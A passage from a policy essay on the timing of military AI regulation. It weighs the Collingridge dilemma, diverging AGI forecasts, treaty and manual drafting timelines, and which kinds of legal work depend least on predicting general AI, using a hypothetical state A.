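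Drafters can also focus on the wrong danger. *Innovation-Proof Governance for Military AI?*, an earlier paper by Maas, warns that technology may bypass rules that deal only with human control of autonomous weapons. The UN experts' definition has this weakness because it does not cover an AI that plans a whole campaign for officers to carry out.

Mistakes like these tend to last because, as The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) explains, agreement on rules is hard to reach and institutions prefer stability, so rules often persist after the evidence has changed. An article in Lawfare concludes that regulating too early does more damage than studying further. The Dispatch makes a similar case with the real option, an idea from finance, which has value because its holder can wait for more information before committing.

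Those arguments come from ordinary domestic regulation, where a bad rule mainly wastes money and discourages investment. In war, a bad rule could also cause deaths, for instance by banning a forecasting tool that would have saved the villagers on the bridge. But people can also die because there is no rule, so waiting is not automatically the cautious choice.

Few lawyers understand both targeting and machine learning, and those who do are already needed to address present harms. According to Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026), outdated target data probably caused the strike on the school in Minab. A lawyer who spends 2027 on general AI will not be working on how often armies should recheck their target lists. Suppose A has ten suitable lawyers, each of whom can complete four weapons reviews a year. If three of them work on a general AI manual for three years, A will complete 36 fewer reviews.

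Less of the early work is wasted if it also applies to the systems armies have now. A rule that someone must recheck old targets before a strike, for example, would apply to those systems as well as to general AI. Winter and Bullock think the stakes justify almost unlimited public spending on preparation, even if 95% of it proves useless, and they may be right about the money. They also want governments to train more experts, which is a reason to begin early, because experienced targeting lawyers take years to train however large the budget.

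Preparation can also make a forecast look more certain than it is. Völkerrechtsblog uses deep-sea mining to illustrate "prophetic capture", in which regulators organise their procedures around a future that interested parties have declared inevitable. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly argues that the promise of imminent AGI is distorting debates about AI's effects on society. If A's defence ministry sets up a large office for general AI law, companies could cite it as proof that A needs to buy their systems soon. The ministry could reduce this risk by choosing work that would be useful even without general AI.

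Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* doubts that advance agreements work at all. After the First World War, a naval arms race continued for four years despite good arguments against it. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty became possible only when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships. Starting talks early may therefore achieve nothing until governments' incentives change. But when they do change, governments will need definitions, draft texts and people who understand the subject, and early work can supply these even if nobody is ready to sign.

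### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained in 1980 why both early and late regulation are difficult. At first a technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harms to decide what control it needs. By the time the harms are clear, people and institutions have come to depend on it, and control, in Collingridge's words, "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

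In 2027, A's parliament could ban the use of general AI to plan attacks with little disruption, because no such system exists yet. But it could not know whether the ban would reduce or increase civilian deaths. By 2040, it might have several years of records showing that the system underestimates deaths in towns. But by then A might have closed its planning school, and its allies might have connected their own systems to A's, so removing the AI could leave A unable to defend itself.

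The dilemma is worse for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that new technologies are easier to manage when they cause harm in familiar ways. A new factory may use an unfamiliar process, but its chimney emits chemicals that regulators already understand. Civil aviation's risks are hard to calculate, but they are manageable because skilled organisations run it and nearly everyone wants it to be safe, so regulators can require several layers of protection.

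Weakly defined technologies are among the hardest to regulate, and the article lists AI as one of them. A single name covers many different activities, so a rule may restrict harmless ones, miss dangerous ones, or let developers avoid it by making small technical changes.

The harms of general AI in war are familiar, but the term "general AI" is poorly defined. Although A's system used a surprising method when it opened the dam, lawyers have long known why armies should not drown villagers. They can write duties based on that harm without knowing how the system works. A rule that "no army may use general AI" would lead to disputes over which systems qualify. The dilemma is therefore much less serious for a rule about who must judge whether six deaths are too many than for a rule about a type of software.

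Collingridge also suggested ways to make later control easier, such as keeping several technical options open, choosing systems that tolerate mistakes, and avoiding dependence on a few large units. A could follow this advice by keeping its human planners in practice and buying AI from more than one supplier. If the records in 2040 turned out badly, parliament could then act on them. Genus and Stirling draw on related work that favours exploring alternative scenarios over seeking complete knowledge of the future.

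### Forecasts of general AI

The most prominent forecasts from late 2026 differ by more than a decade, partly because the forecasters mean different things.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Legg uses the term for a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, uses a stricter definition of AGI that requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) reports that Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years.

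Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, is more doubtful. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that rapid, self-reinforcing progress would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Two weeks earlier, Patel had written in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030.

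| Forecaster | What the forecast covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | AI that can do what people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Patel | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

General AI probably falls between Legg's definition and Hassabis's. Erdil's 2040 forecast does not directly conflict with Legg's, because AI could match skilled people at most tasks well before it automated everything. Legg and Hassabis work for a company that benefits if people expect AGI soon, though this does not make them wrong. None of the four forecasts is about armies, which might adopt general AI within weeks or spend years testing it.

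Governments may not get a clear warning before general AI arrives. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that nobody knows when it will be developed, and that nobody may know until it is too late for states to act. It adds that people can overlook abilities AI already has. For example, in May 2025 the New York Times repeated a claim that there was no hard evidence of AI recognising irony, although models had often done so since at least late 2024.

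### How long states might go without rules

The value of an early start depends heavily on how long the work takes. The European Union needed more than three years to pass its AI Act, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The Closing Window for AI Governance*. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014 and will still be drafting in 2028. It is therefore reasonable to assume that a new treaty would take ten years, while a defence ministry could probably write a detailed manual in two years.

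The table shows how many years states would have general AI without finished rules, depending on when they start the legal work and when armies can first use general AI. For example, work that starts in 2027 and takes ten years ends in 2037. If armies can first use general AI in 2033, states would have it for four years before the rules are finished.

| Work | General AI in 2028 | General AI in 2033 | General AI in 2040 |
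|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years, begun in 2027 | 9 years | 4 years | 0 years |
| Ten years, begun in 2032 | 14 years | 9 years | 2 years |
| Two years, begun in 2027 | 1 year | 0 years | 0 years |
| Two years, begun in 2032 | 6 years | 1 year | 0 years |

If general AI arrives in 2028, waiting until 2032 to start adds five years to the gap for both the treaty and the manual. If it arrives in 2033, waiting adds five years for the treaty but only one for the manual. If it arrives in 2040, a treaty started in 2032 is still two years late, while the manual is ready in time even if the ministry waits. Starting early therefore helps slow work across a wider range of arrival dates.

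A ministry could also wait for a warning instead of a fixed date. Suppose A learns that its army will have general AI in a year. If it starts the manual then, its officers will go one year without guidance, but if it also waits until then to propose a treaty, they will go nine years. Waiting for a warning is therefore reasonable for work that can be done quickly, provided the warning comes, but a poor plan for work that takes many years.

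The table also shows that starting early is not enough. If states begin a treaty in 2027 and general AI arrives in 2028, the treaty still comes nine years late. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, note that AI companies can already change global security faster than states can design rules. A government that takes the earliest forecasts seriously needs a measure it can finish in a year or two, even if it also wants a treaty.

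### The risk of a wrong rule

So far the comparison has assumed that early rules are as good as late ones. Suppose instead that a text has a 40% chance of not fitting general AI if states finish it before the technology arrives, and a 10% chance if they finish it afterwards. Suppose also that replacing a bad text takes as long as writing the first one, and that a bad rule is no better than none. The numbers are invented, but they show how the two risks interact.

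If general AI arrives in 2040, a treaty begun in 2027 is ready three years early, but there is a 40% chance that states will then spend ten years replacing it, which is four bad years on average. If states begin in 2032 instead, they have no treaty for the first two years of general AI and then a 10% chance of another ten bad years, which makes three on average. The next table shows the same calculation for every case.

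| Work | General AI in 2028 | General AI in 2033 | General AI in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years, begun in 2027 | 10 years | 5 years | 4 years |
| Ten years, begun in 2032 | 15 years | 10 years | 3 years |
| Two years, begun in 2027 | 1.2 years | 0.8 years | 0.8 years |
| Two years, begun in 2032 | 6.2 years | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |

Waiting is now better in just one case, when the law is a treaty and general AI arrives in 2040. On these numbers, a government that considers only the three dates would not prefer to start the treaty late unless it were more than 83% sure of 2040. This is because a treaty begun in 2027 would still be unfinished in 2028 or 2033, so its drafters could see general AI before they settled the text. The text is most likely to fit the technology badly if they finish it well before general AI arrives.

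Negotiators could reduce that risk by starting early but leaving the technical definitions until last. Keeping those definitions open would be the hard part, because governments are reluctant to reopen wording after years of trading concessions over it.

The result depends on the assumptions. If a bad rule did twice as much harm as having no rule, waiting would also be slightly better for the manual in the case where general AI arrives in 2033. The calculation also leaves out the experts' time and assumes that talks that start earlier finish earlier. If Leicht is right, treaty talks begun in 2027 might make no progress until governments' incentives changed in 2035, and most of their head start would disappear.

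### Which legal work depends least on prediction?

Winter and Bullock propose building a government's capacity to respond instead of writing detailed rules now, which would largely avoid the problem of prediction. Their proposal concerns domestic regulation, but it also helps to sort legal work on war. The following table orders that work from least to most dependent on predicting general AI.

| Work | What it has to predict | How A could correct a mistake |
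|---|---|---|
| Official positions on existing duties | Very little | Publish a new position, unless the old one was a binding promise |
| Review procedures | That models will keep changing after approval | Rewrite the procedure |
| Scenario exercises | Several possible futures, none of which has to come true | Run a different exercise |
| Contract terms | What suppliers can deliver over the next few years | Renegotiate or let the contract expire |
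| General principles | Which decisions people will still want to make themselves | Persuade other states, if they have adopted the principle too |
| Technology-specific bans | Which systems will exist, how they will work and what else they will do | Amend or leave the treaty |

An official position can concern duties that A already has. A might state that a named officer must decide whether the expected civilian deaths at the bridge are excessive, whatever advice the officer receives. That would be useful for the models A has now, whether or not the next one is a general AI. The position could still prove wrong if machines turned out to judge better than officers, so A should give its reasons to let a later government tell whether they still hold.

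Review procedures are nearly as safe a choice, because suppliers already update models after armies approve them. Their wording can still cause trouble. The EU's AI Act, for example, regulates models, but Winter and Bullock report that it is often unclear when a modified model counts as a new one. A could avoid part of this problem by making yearly revisions to its list of changes that require a new review.

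In a scenario exercise, A's lawyers could spend one day on each of three futures: general AI arrives in 2028 through a routine software update, B gets it first in 2033, or progress stalls. They would draft the orders A's officers would need in each case. An order that appears in all three drafts, perhaps a limit on which networks an AI can enter, is a good candidate for early adoption. The exercise takes a few days and binds nobody. The main risk is that the organisers choose three versions of the future they already expect.

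Contract terms involve more prediction because they must specify what a supplier will provide. In its contracts, A could require records of the system's actions, notice before each update, and the right to test a new version before using it. If those terms prove unsuitable, A is bound by them only until the contract ends. But a ministry that signs a five-year contract in 2027 could be using general AI under it by 2030, so it should also reserve the right to suspend the system if its abilities change sharply.

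General principles need little technical prediction and last much longer than specific rules. The rule against unnecessary suffering has outlived the weight limit that states attached to it in 1868. A principle that people must decide whether to go to war could last as well, because it doesn't mention any particular kind of software, though it assumes that people will still want to make that decision. A vague principle may also give engineers very little guidance, which is a serious weakness for anyone who, like Jensen, wants the law to influence design.

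A ban on a specific technology depends most on prediction and is usually the hardest to correct. Winter and Bullock suggest two ways to make such rules more flexible. An agency could update the definitions more easily than a legislature can, or a rule could take effect only after a specified event. For example, A's parliament could provide that if a model passes a set test of planning attacks without help, the army may not connect it to weapons until an outside body has examined it. Parliament would not have to predict when general AI will arrive, but it would need a test that measures the right ability and that developers cannot easily game.

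Flexible definitions are harder to arrange between states, because B may not trust an international agency to expand a treaty without its consent. A less formal network might work better. The ICRC's *New types of weapons need new forms of governance*, a 2018 blog post that does not represent the organisation's official view, argues that the CCW is too rigid and slow for fast-changing technology. It suggests the Financial Action Task Force as one model. The task force has no legal authority, but it sets standards against money laundering and has its members review one another. A and its allies could similarly examine each other's AI review procedures and update the standards each year. The post acknowledges that such methods may not work for weapons, and B would be unlikely to show A how it tests its targeting software.
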